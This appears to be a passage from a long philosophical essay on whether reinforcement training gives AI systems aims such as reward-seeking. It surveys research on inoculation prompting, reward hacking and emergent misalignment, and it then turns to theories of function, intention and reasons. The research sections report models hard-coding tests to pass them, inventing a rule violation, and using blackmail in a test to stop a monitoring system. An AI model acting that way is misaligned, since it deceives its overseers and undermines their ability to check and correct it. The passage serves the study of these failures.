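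The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it before testing. This time the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in all three runs, but the model learned a different general habit from each.

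Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. In the earlier one-parameter model of next-token prediction, the update on a correct word is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the update is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the update is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

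The effect of an instruction depends on what the model has already learned. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" had about as strong an effect as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect in the expected direction, and Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

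Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) come closer to the postage case in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same idea. They trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that all hard-coded the one test the model could see, and it learned to do the same on new problems. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later hard-coded less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four prompts of this kind, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training answer hard-coded the test. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse, so a mere difference between the training and test prompts does not explain the result.

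In four settings, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to suppress it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the idea that inoculation works by making the behaviour unsurprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models with safety training refused to write hate speech even when the prompt asked for it, and that the prompt then failed to keep them from learning it, which fits the same explanation. But none of the prompts made the Qwen model hack before training, and inoculation still worked on it, so the explanation is incomplete.

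These experiments clearly show a change in behaviour, but it is harder to say whether they show a change of aim. Speaking Spanish is more like a habit than an aim, and hard-coding a test could be a habit too. The model may also have learned the trait but tied it to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* raises this objection after repeating seven of the setups from the two papers. A model that hacks only when the training prompt is present will hack less once the prompt is removed, even though it has learned to hack.

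The two original papers contain evidence on both sides. The poor results with unrelated instructions suggest that the meaning of the prompt matters. But Tan and colleagues could still bring out inoculated traits fairly easily with other prompts, and one of Wichers and colleagues' models hacked more than a normally trained one when they asked it to. Inoculation seems to have limited when that model hacked without removing the tendency.

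### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) in effect ran the reverse of inoculation. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. The model wrote special cases in 28% of its attempts. The researchers sampled up to ten attempts per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

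Azarbal and colleagues then trained the model on these examples in two runs. When they left the instruction in place, the model hacked less afterwards. When they deleted it, the model hacked more than it had originally on new problems of the same kind. Both runs used the same training responses, none of which contained a hack.

The explanation appears to lie in the reasoning the model wrote before each program. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the 146 examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the test, then decided to write the correct logic. Thoughts about passing tests at any cost are unsurprising when the instruction is present, but they are surprising without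 it, and the updates then make the model more inclined to have them.

The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a great deal to begin with, but in every model deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so a hidden signature of that model in the text can't fully explain an effect that other models also showed.

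Turner sees the experiment as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that lead to an output, so it matters why a system gave the right answer. A reader replied that the experiment tests something weaker. Training a model on reasoning it wrote will make that reasoning more likely, but the updates do this in whatever way is easiest for the network, which need not involve the computation that originally produced the text.

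This objection seems right. It also means that the experiment is not a pure case of underdetermination, because the output included the reasoning, and a model that had never considered cheating would have written something else. Training on the programs alone would better test whether correct answers can pass on the hidden reasons behind them, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The experiment does show that a grader who looks only at the final program can leave a system's inclinations undetermined, even if every verdict is correct. But the model may not have acquired an aim of passing tests, since an increased readiness to think about tests would also produce more hacking.

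### What a model believes about cheating

The experiments so far changed the prompt during training. Others change the model's beliefs before training, or the principles behind the answers it trains on. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a small model that they had trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them about safety. Every copy had the same prompts, but a larger model had revised each copy's safety answers to fit one of four short constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans.

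Copies trained on safety examples only about harassment, or only about illegal acts, still became safer in general, including on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from the data. They also tended to endorse the outlook of their own constitution. For example, a consequentialist copy agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with statements about duty. An answer that declines to help a shoplifter might rest on the harm to the shopkeeper or on a rule against theft, and the model seems able to learn the difference and apply it elsewhere. Del Pinal and colleagues use Goodman's term "projectability" for how well an outlook extends to new cases, and they found that the four outlooks differed in projectability. They connect this to the persona selection model, the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly draws out characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining.

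The answers in this study were not identical, though, so they could produce different training losses. And the researchers measured the models' outlooks by asking whether they would endorse certain statements, which may not reveal what moves a model to act.

An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a specific reason for this caution. It studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by exiting the program before the tests ran. The models learned to do this nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then evaluated them on tasks unrelated to coding and averaged the scores over ten measures. In one task, a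 model working as a trading assistant learned that its firm would expand the use of AI if one more human manager broke the rules, and it had the chance to invent a violation.

Jose and Stastny kept the coding problems and the reward the same and varied how the model was likely to regard hacking. Models trained with no special framing had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with a prompt that described hacking as acceptable in this setting still learned to hack, but their scores on the other tests were about as low as those of models that had never learned to hack.

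For the remaining models, the researchers tried to teach the same idea beforehand by training them on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents in which reward hacking helped developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards these models spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debate, and rated their own hacks more highly. They still became more misaligned than the models with no framing, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55, although one would expect them to respond to the coding problems much as a model with a permissive prompt does.

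Some of the difference existed before the coding problems began, because the documents alone had made the model worse on one of the ten measures, a test in which it could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. But the difference in final scores remained when Jose and Stastny left that measure out. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad conduct, and that this outweighed the reassuring message. In a comparison experiment, they used documents to link hacking with particular ethical stances, and models that later learned to hack adopted those stances. It may therefore be easier to create a new association than to override an existing one.

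These results come closer to showing a change of aim than the Spanish experiments do. All the models hacked, but they differed in whether they would frame a colleague or resist monitoring, which an agent might do as a means to an end. However, each test presents a tempting end together with a means to it, and none varies the means to see whether the model's choices change too. The results show that the models' broad dispositions differ, but not which aim, if any, lies behind them.

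The findings may not hold for other models. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports similar training on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent and appeared mostly in one or two of the tests. Jose and Stastny note that the institute's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. If the effect of a framing depends on what a network already associates with hacking, we would expect results to vary between models, but the evidence does not establish that this is the cause.

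### What might favour reward-seeking

Among the aims that fit a training history, reward-seeking has a possible advantage, which is that it could be useful in any environment with a grader. A simple mathematical model shows when this might matter. Suppose that in a fraction q of its attempts, a system reasons about what the grader rewards and acts on its conclusion. These attempts earn an average reward of G. In the other attempts, it relies on skills specific to the task and earns an average of L. Its expected reward is then:

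qG + (1 − q)L

If q depends on a parameter in the same way as the bandit policy's probability of pulling left, the average update to that parameter is proportional to q(1 − q)(G − L). Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while G is larger than L, and it spreads slowly when q is small. Meanwhile, the system is improving at the task. If L depends on its own parameter in the same way, the average update to that parameter is proportional to (1 − q)L(1 − L).

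Suppose q is 0.01, G is 0.8 and L is 0.3. The update towards reward-seeking is about 0.005, while the update towards better task skills is about 0.21, roughly forty times larger. Task skills will probably catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will then lose its advantage. Reward-seeking could still dominate in a single environment if it started with a large enough advantage or if the task skills were hard to learn.

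Now suppose there are 100 environments with the same starting figures, and that reward-seeking, the tendency to reason about the grader, carries over fully between them while task skills do not carry over at all. In one pass through the environments, reward-seeking receives 100 updates of 0.005, or about 0.5 in total, while the skills for any one task still receive only 0.21, so reward-seeking now grows faster. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to outgrow the task skills. In simulations where environments varied in how similar they were and how fast the system learned, reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the task skills.

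The model shows how varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, but most of the result comes from its assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and treats reward-seeking as a single tendency that is the same everywhere. It also leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader and the possibility that a system needs task skills to use its conclusions. For example, a system that has worked out that the grader checks for correct postage charges still has to write the program. Nobody has yet checked the model against measurements from real training.

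Many things other than reward-seeking transfer between environments, such as arithmetic or a habit of reading the specification carefully. An aim of doing what the user wants could transfer just as well. The model compares reward-seeking only with skills that are useful for one task, so it gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to beat another general aim. If the graders are good, the two aims lead to the same outputs, and the underdetermination argument applies again. Reward-seeking has the advantage where graders make mistakes that a system can predict, or where thinking about the grader helps the system work out what an unclear task requires.

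The evidence on transfer is mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four environments with different loopholes. In one, the model could alter its own score, and in another it graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and this transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", less fully than in the example above. Golechha and colleagues offered only three kinds of hack, and they suspect that their models just memorised these. They think a wider variety might have taught the models to look for exploits in general, as we would expect if the number of environments matters in the way the model implies.

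## What makes an aim the system's own

Two trained systems can earn the same rewards even though one aims at coins and the other at the end of the level. Some fact about the systems must make their aims differ. One view is that this fact is historical, because an internal state is directed at whatever selection or learning preserved it for. Another is that it is the state's present role, meaning how the state now produces and adjusts behaviour. If the historical view is right, training might determine a system's aims, even though training a policy on reward does not by definition make it pursue reward.

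### Functions from history

A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only pumping is its function. On the etiological theory of functions, this is because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping that earlier hearts did, and the noise contributed nothing. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man who grips a live pole and can't let go because of the current. His grip conducts the current and persists because it does, but conducting electricity is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by requiring that functions arise from a process of selection.

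A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because selection preserved such glands for secreting it. The theory provides a standard of success and failure without appealing to anyone's intentions, and philosophers of mind have used it to explain error. If a brain state has the function of occurring when a cat is in view, and it occurs when some crumpled paper blows past, the perceiver has mistaken the paper for a cat.

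In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training is enough like natural selection for the theory to apply to language models. Parameter settings that reduce the loss tend to persist, so their function is to do whatever reduced it. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and parameter updates are not, since both processes provide a standard for normal and abnormal operation. Training also lacks a population of rivals, but Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection, on which it is enough that some things persist and others do not, even if nothing reproduces.

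### How learning makes content a cause

Fred Dretske used learning to solve a further problem. If a brain state makes a bird peck, the state's electrical and chemical properties seem enough to cause the pecking. What the state is about seems as irrelevant as the meaning of a soprano's words when her high note shatters a glass.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce the output in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. If the state had been correlated with gravel instead, pecking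 would not have brought a good taste and the connection would not have formed. The state now makes the bird peck, and it has this effect because of what it indicates. Dretske is willing to call it a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

The system that repaired the postage program could meet these conditions too. Suppose its network has a pattern of activity that tends to occur when a program and its specification disagree. In training, edits that followed this pattern tended to earn reward, so the updates strengthened the link between the pattern and making such edits. The pattern now leads the system to correct the comparison, and it has this effect because it indicates a disagreement. This comes close to acting for a reason, and training made it possible.

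Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same arrangement. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as performing actions, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own but accepts the requirement for the sake of argument.

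### From functions to goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Some pattern in its network correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. It meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it has no goal and performs a function, as the heart does.

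The difference, Butlin argues, is that AlexNet's training took no account of what its outputs led to. A label has no effect on the next photograph. In reinforcement learning an action changes the situation, so it can be worth taking only for what it makes possible later. In Q-learning, for example, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

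R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that reading the postage specification earns nothing and that the repair it makes possible earns 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each adjustment removes the whole error. After one successful repair, the estimate for repairing is 1. The next time the system reads the specification, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9, so the estimate for reading rises to 0.9 because reading leads to the repair.

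On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if it has learned, in the right way, to produce some outputs selectively in response to inputs. The learning must respond to information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes. A system stays an agent after developers freeze its parameters, because its outputs still result from that learning. Systems that only solve bandit problems are not generally agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the situation. A system that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

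This account suggests an argument that reinforcement learning makes reward a system's aim. A goal is a standard of success for the whole system, and the system's history provides that standard. In reinforcement learning, behaviours persist because they contributed to reward. So if a system acts for the sake of whatever made its behaviour persist, it acts for the sake of reward.

### Flies or small dark things

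A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, because its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. In its ancestors' surroundings, nearly all such things were flies or other food. The frogs that caught small dark things were therefore the frogs that caught flies, and both descriptions fit the history of selection. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the response is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small dark things.

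Neander holds, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, because these reliably produce it. Millikan gives more weight to the mechanisms that use the state, which benefit only if the thing is food. The two can agree on every fact about the toad's evolution and still disagree about what the state represents. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this as the main objection to such theories: if history does not give a mechanism a determinate function, it can't give a mental state a determinate content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the same dispute about whether a group of neurons represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which it is, but are reluctant to say there is no answer.

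The postage case has the same structure. When the tests are good, a correct program makes the tests pass, passing makes the grader give a reward, and the reward leads to an update. Each of these steps helped preserve the system's tendency to repair programs, so each could be what the tendency is for. Reward is the last step before the update, but that doesn't make it the aim, just as offspring aren't the object of the frog's snapping even though the frog has them.

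This problem goes deeper than the question of why training produced one policy and not another, because we may know the policy and its whole history and still have several accounts of what it was for. A more varied history would help rule some out. For example, if the system had earned reward on tasks with wrong tests by adding special cases, selection for writing correct code could not explain why those edits persisted. But if the grader rewards every pass and nothing else, varying the tasks will not distinguish selection for passing from selection for reward.

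### A duplicate without a history

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence assembles a perfect physical copy of a man. Many people feel that this Swampman would have thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses this intuition through rhetorical questions about whether he has eyes, hands and passions, and whether he laughs if you tickle him. On the theories of Millikan, Dretske and Neander, he has no thoughts, at least at first, because nothing in him has a history of selection or learning.

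A random number generator could in principle produce a file with the same parameters as the trained coding system, though the chance is negligible. A network with those parameters would give every output the same probability as the original does. It would repair the postage program just as reliably and add the special case for a 3 kg parcel just as often. On the historical view, only the original would have aims.

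Some defenders of the view accept this result, including Butlin, who thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these theories are about the real nature of mental states, and that being able to recognise such states doesn't make us experts on their nature, just as recognising water doesn't teach us its chemistry. This is a fair answer to an appeal to intuition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what moved the system to make an edit, or what it will do next, because the two networks now work the same way.

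Butlin also discusses a more realistic case, since developers often train one model on the outputs of another. In this case, they use supervised learning to train a system to copy a reinforcement-trained agent. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning did not depend on the consequences of its outputs. Such a copy may have learned only the original's usual responses, or it may adapt as the original does when the situation changes. Butlin's test does not depend on this difference, even though it affects what the copy will do.

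### Why a function is not yet an aim

Even if someone solved both problems, so that history gave every state in a network a determinate function, it wouldn't follow that the system acts for the sake of reward.

The state that makes Dretske's bird peck is about red pellets. The pellets' good taste explains why learning connected this state to pecking, but the state isn't about taste, and Dretske's conditions don't require the bird to represent taste at all. Reward plays the same role in the postage case as taste does for the bird. It explains why a certain pattern leads to repairs, but the pattern is about a mismatch between the program and its specification. On Dretske's theory, the system therefore has a reason that isn't about reward.

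In Butlin's definition, too, the learning process has the function of promoting feedback, and the resulting policy might be directed at something else. A mechanism inside the policy might also have an aim that the whole system lacks. David Velleman similarly holds that an aim can belong to a mechanism in a person rather than to the person.

The coin agent shows that function and aim can differ. The agent's tendency to go right persisted in training because it led to coins, so on the historical view the tendency has the function of getting coins, and it fails to perform that function when the agent runs past a coin to the end of the level. That may be true, but the agent does not behave as if it were trying to get the coin and failing. If it has an aim, the aim is something like going right, which is also what someone would need to know to predict its next move.

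A system's training history explains why its policy has certain tendencies, and it can provide a standard for judging when they fail. But to find out what moved the system to act, we need to look at what was operating inside it when it acted.

### Acting because of a reason

Suppose a programmer has two reasons to repair the postage program. She wants the shop's customers to pay the right price, and she wants to impress a colleague who is watching. She knows the repair would achieve both, and she makes it. She could still have done it only to impress her colleague.

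Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without performing it for that reason. On his account, the reason a person acts on consists of a desire and a related belief that together cause the act. Likewise, a trained system made its edit in order to please the grader only if its representation of the grader helped produce the edit. It is not enough to find that the system represents the grader and that the edit would please the grader.

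But causing the act is not enough either. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused what would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go in order to satisfy it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of saying in general what distinguishes the right kind of chain from the deviant kind.

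A language model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it writes so much about what the grader might check that it nearly runs out of space, so it submits the simplest repair, which happens to get full marks. Thinking about the grader caused the model to submit this repair, but the model did not submit it to get the marks. An experimenter who deleted those thoughts and saw the answer change would have identified a cause of the answer, but not the model's reason for giving it.

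One remedy is to ask whether the behaviour would have changed if the means to the end had been different. If the climber could have got free of the weight only by tightening his grip, the same thought would still have unnerved him and loosened his grip. A man who was trying to get free would have tightened it. The weak definition of an aim refers to changes in the means because it uses this same test. The test doesn't rule out every deviant chain, since a chain might be sensitive to the means by accident.

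### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical definition of the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurance would pay out anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, which is more than 6, so he intended to get the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, which is less than 6. He therefore didn't intend to destroy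 the car, even if he knew it would happen.

The full definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π′:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π]

U is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are by the agent's standards, and E is the expected value given its beliefs. Y is a set of outcomes, fixed at the values they would have had under π. The definition allows them to be fixed in only some circumstances, because an agent may cause an outcome in one case that would have happened anyway in another. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances.

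The smallest-set requirement handles acts done for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and giving also puts her on a mailing list. Each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 2, and she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would not. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest set, and since each benefit belongs to such a set, she intends all three. Guaranteeing her a place on the mailing list wouldn't affect her choice, so she doesn't intend to join it.

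The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. So if the postage system alters its code to pass an incorrect test, what we can learn about its aim depends on which outcome we guarantee. If the system learns that the test will pass anyway, it has no need to alter the code, whether it wanted the pass for its own sake or for the score. If it learns that the score is guaranteed but the test is not, it will stop only if it wanted the pass for the score.

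Because the definition relies on the agent's beliefs, it handles one well-known deviant chain. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so on this definition he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over. The climber's case is harder because he knows exactly what will happen if he loosens his grip, yet he never decides to loosen it. Ward and colleagues start from a decision, so their definition doesn't determine whether a given output was a decision.

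### Early results with trained systems

Researchers can't easily read a system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under this definition, an outcome is intended if fixing it changes the system's behaviour, and the requirement to find the smallest set still applies. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy after any such change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

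Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to the coin agents. The original agent keeps going right even when the coin is directly in front of it, which suggests that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changes course, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every smaller set of outcomes isn't feasible.

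Ward and colleagues' results for language models are early and come from a few short conversations with GPT-4, released in 2023. When a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help and not attempting self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept giving hints when the user said "apple".

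The last example went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. The aspirin case may have a similar problem, since news of an ambulance changes what good medical advice is.

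### Aims as predictions

Dennett's interpretationism requires even less. On this view, a system has an aim if attributing the aim, along with suitable beliefs, is the best way to predict and explain its behaviour. The beliefs are needed because an aim predicts an action only in combination with beliefs about how to achieve it. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to the aim.

Interpretationism avoids both of the historical view's problems. The duplicate network has the same aims as the original because it does the same things. The frog's response is directed at small dark things if that description better predicts what the frog will snap at. When two rewards fit every possible choice equally well, an interpretationist can say there is no further fact about which one the system pursues.

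Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure. Their measure is the probability of drawing a policy from those that are nearly optimal for randomly chosen rewards, divided by the probability of drawing it at random from all policies. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. In artificial environments with 10 states and four actions, one of the best clues was whether a policy kept choosing actions that left it in the same state. Policies that pursued a reward did this less often.

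They also tried a version of this on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token of the answers to maths problems and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, as an analogue of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. This is preliminary evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but the classifier may have detected only how often a copy received feedback, not its goals.

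The main problem with interpretationism is that it makes aims too easy to have. An enormous table of stored responses could behave just like a skilled programmer, and an interpretationist would have to say that it wants to write working code. On Davidson's causal view, it would also matter whether anything in the table corresponded to a desire that could cause its edits to the code.

### Do present systems act for reasons?

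Butlin denies that language models with only pretraining are agents, because a model whose outputs don't affect its training text can't learn to choose a word for the sake of what comes later. By his standard, many current coding systems would be agents, since reinforcement learning trained them on the effects of their own actions. But meeting this standard doesn't establish which goals they have.

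Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can rank high on one and low on another. This approach suits coding systems, which may plan a repair over many steps even when it is unclear what reasons, if any, they act on.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to attribute beliefs and desires to them. In favour, they cite coding agents that break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. Against, they note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents typically begin each session without memories, and that training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The point about users seems weak,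 since an employee can adopt an aim that her employer gave her.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess, or there may be a stable aim behind the variety, such as pleasing the user. If a model adds special cases to pass wrong tests under one instruction and reports the tests under another, its aim may have changed on the first reply, but on the second a single aim must explain both behaviors. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how far models' strategies survive changes of prompt.

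Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not act for reasons at all, because drawing a token at random from the model's probabilities is neither deliberation nor commitment. He mainly concludes that such models can't be morally responsible, since responsibility requires an agent whose thoughts have meaning for the agent itself and who can regard its acts as its own. He compares a model's words to a thermometer reading of 22°C, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. He argues that the same is true of models that write out their reasoning, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising any reason as a reason.

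Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice. But the random draw is only the last step, and what matters is how the model arrived at the probabilities. Suppose the system gives the corrected comparison a probability of 99% because the figure in the specification is £4, and would give it almost none if the figure were £7. The specification then guides the edit even though the last step is random. The question of what guides the model also remains when developers set it to choose the most probable token every time.

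Keshet supports his claim about meaning by noting that the training objective captures patterns in language, not truth or understanding. This is a weak inference, because a system may acquire abilities that its objective doesn't specify. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Keshet also describes training as predicting existing text, which leaves out reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the effects of its outputs, which is what an agent needs on Butlin's account.

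Keshet's standard for responsibility is also much higher than the usual standard for acting on a reason. A dog may scratch at the door because it wants to go out, and may stop when someone opens another door, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the scratches. A coding system might likewise alter a test because it aims at a high score, without being blameworthy.

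## The constitutive-aim account of reasons

Historical, causal and predictive accounts of aims all allow that an agent could have had quite different aims. But some philosophers think that one aim comes with being an agent, and that reasons for acting depend on it. They came to this idea through a dispute about normative reasons.

### Reasons and existing wants

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) derives the problem from two assumptions. The first is that a reason for someone to do something must be able to sway him towards doing it if he thinks about it rationally. The second is that nothing can sway him towards an act unless it presents the act as a way to get something he wants, or would want once he knew he could get it. Together these seem to imply that people have reasons to do only what serves their existing inclinations.

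Bernard Williams defended this conclusion. He called a reason internal if a person has it only because of their inclinations, and external if they have it whatever their inclinations are. Internalists hold that all reasons are internal, and externalists deny it. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, gives an example supporting each side. If Allen wants to see a film and Betty doesn't, Allen has a reason to go to the cinema that Betty lacks, and the difference seems to lie in what they want. But suppose Allen also wants to murder his uncle, for revenge and an inheritance, and nothing he cares about counts against it. Most people would say that he still has a reason not to do it.

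Christine Korsgaard replied to Bernard Williams in a 1986 article, *Skepticism about Practical Reason*. She argued that a consideration can leave someone unmoved either because it is not a reason for him or because he is not thinking about it rationally. Allen may therefore be indifferent to his uncle's life because he is not thinking rationally. Williams could rule this out only by assuming that nobody can establish a reason independently of the agent's inclinations, which is the point in dispute.

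Velleman finds this reply convincing but thinks it leaves externalists with a difficult task. They have to say which features of an act everyone ought to care about, and then justify calling people irrational if they don't. Korsgaard accepts that her view needs such a justification. Velleman can't prove that there isn't one, but he expects it to be "awfully hard" to find. He also thinks externalists can't avoid the task by saying only that rational people are inclined to do what is rational, because "what is rational" is a formal object, like "winning", and gives people nothing in particular to aim at. Internalists don't have to say what people should care about, but on their view reasons vary with each person's temperament, and they have little to say to Allen.

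Velleman proposes that the influence of every reason depends on a single inclination, which distinguishes agents from everything else. Reasons would then depend on an inclination, as internalists say, but would still apply to every agent, as externalists want, and only agents can have reasons to act.

### Chess and the Success principle

Katsafanas gives the idea a definition. A type of attitude or event, A, constitutively aims at a goal, G, if and only if:

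1. each instance of A aims at G, and
2. aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A.

The second condition implies the first, but he states both for clarity. To derive reasons from such an aim, he adds a principle he calls Success: if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X, and G generates normative reasons for action.

Chess is his example. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try for checkmate, or at least a draw, isn't really playing chess. By the Success principle, a player has a reason to move her rook if that would bring checkmate closer. She may have other aims too, and might pass up a mate in two moves to prolong the game or try out a new strategy. And if her house is on fire, she has a much better reason to leave the board. But checkmate is the only aim she must keep in order to go on playing.

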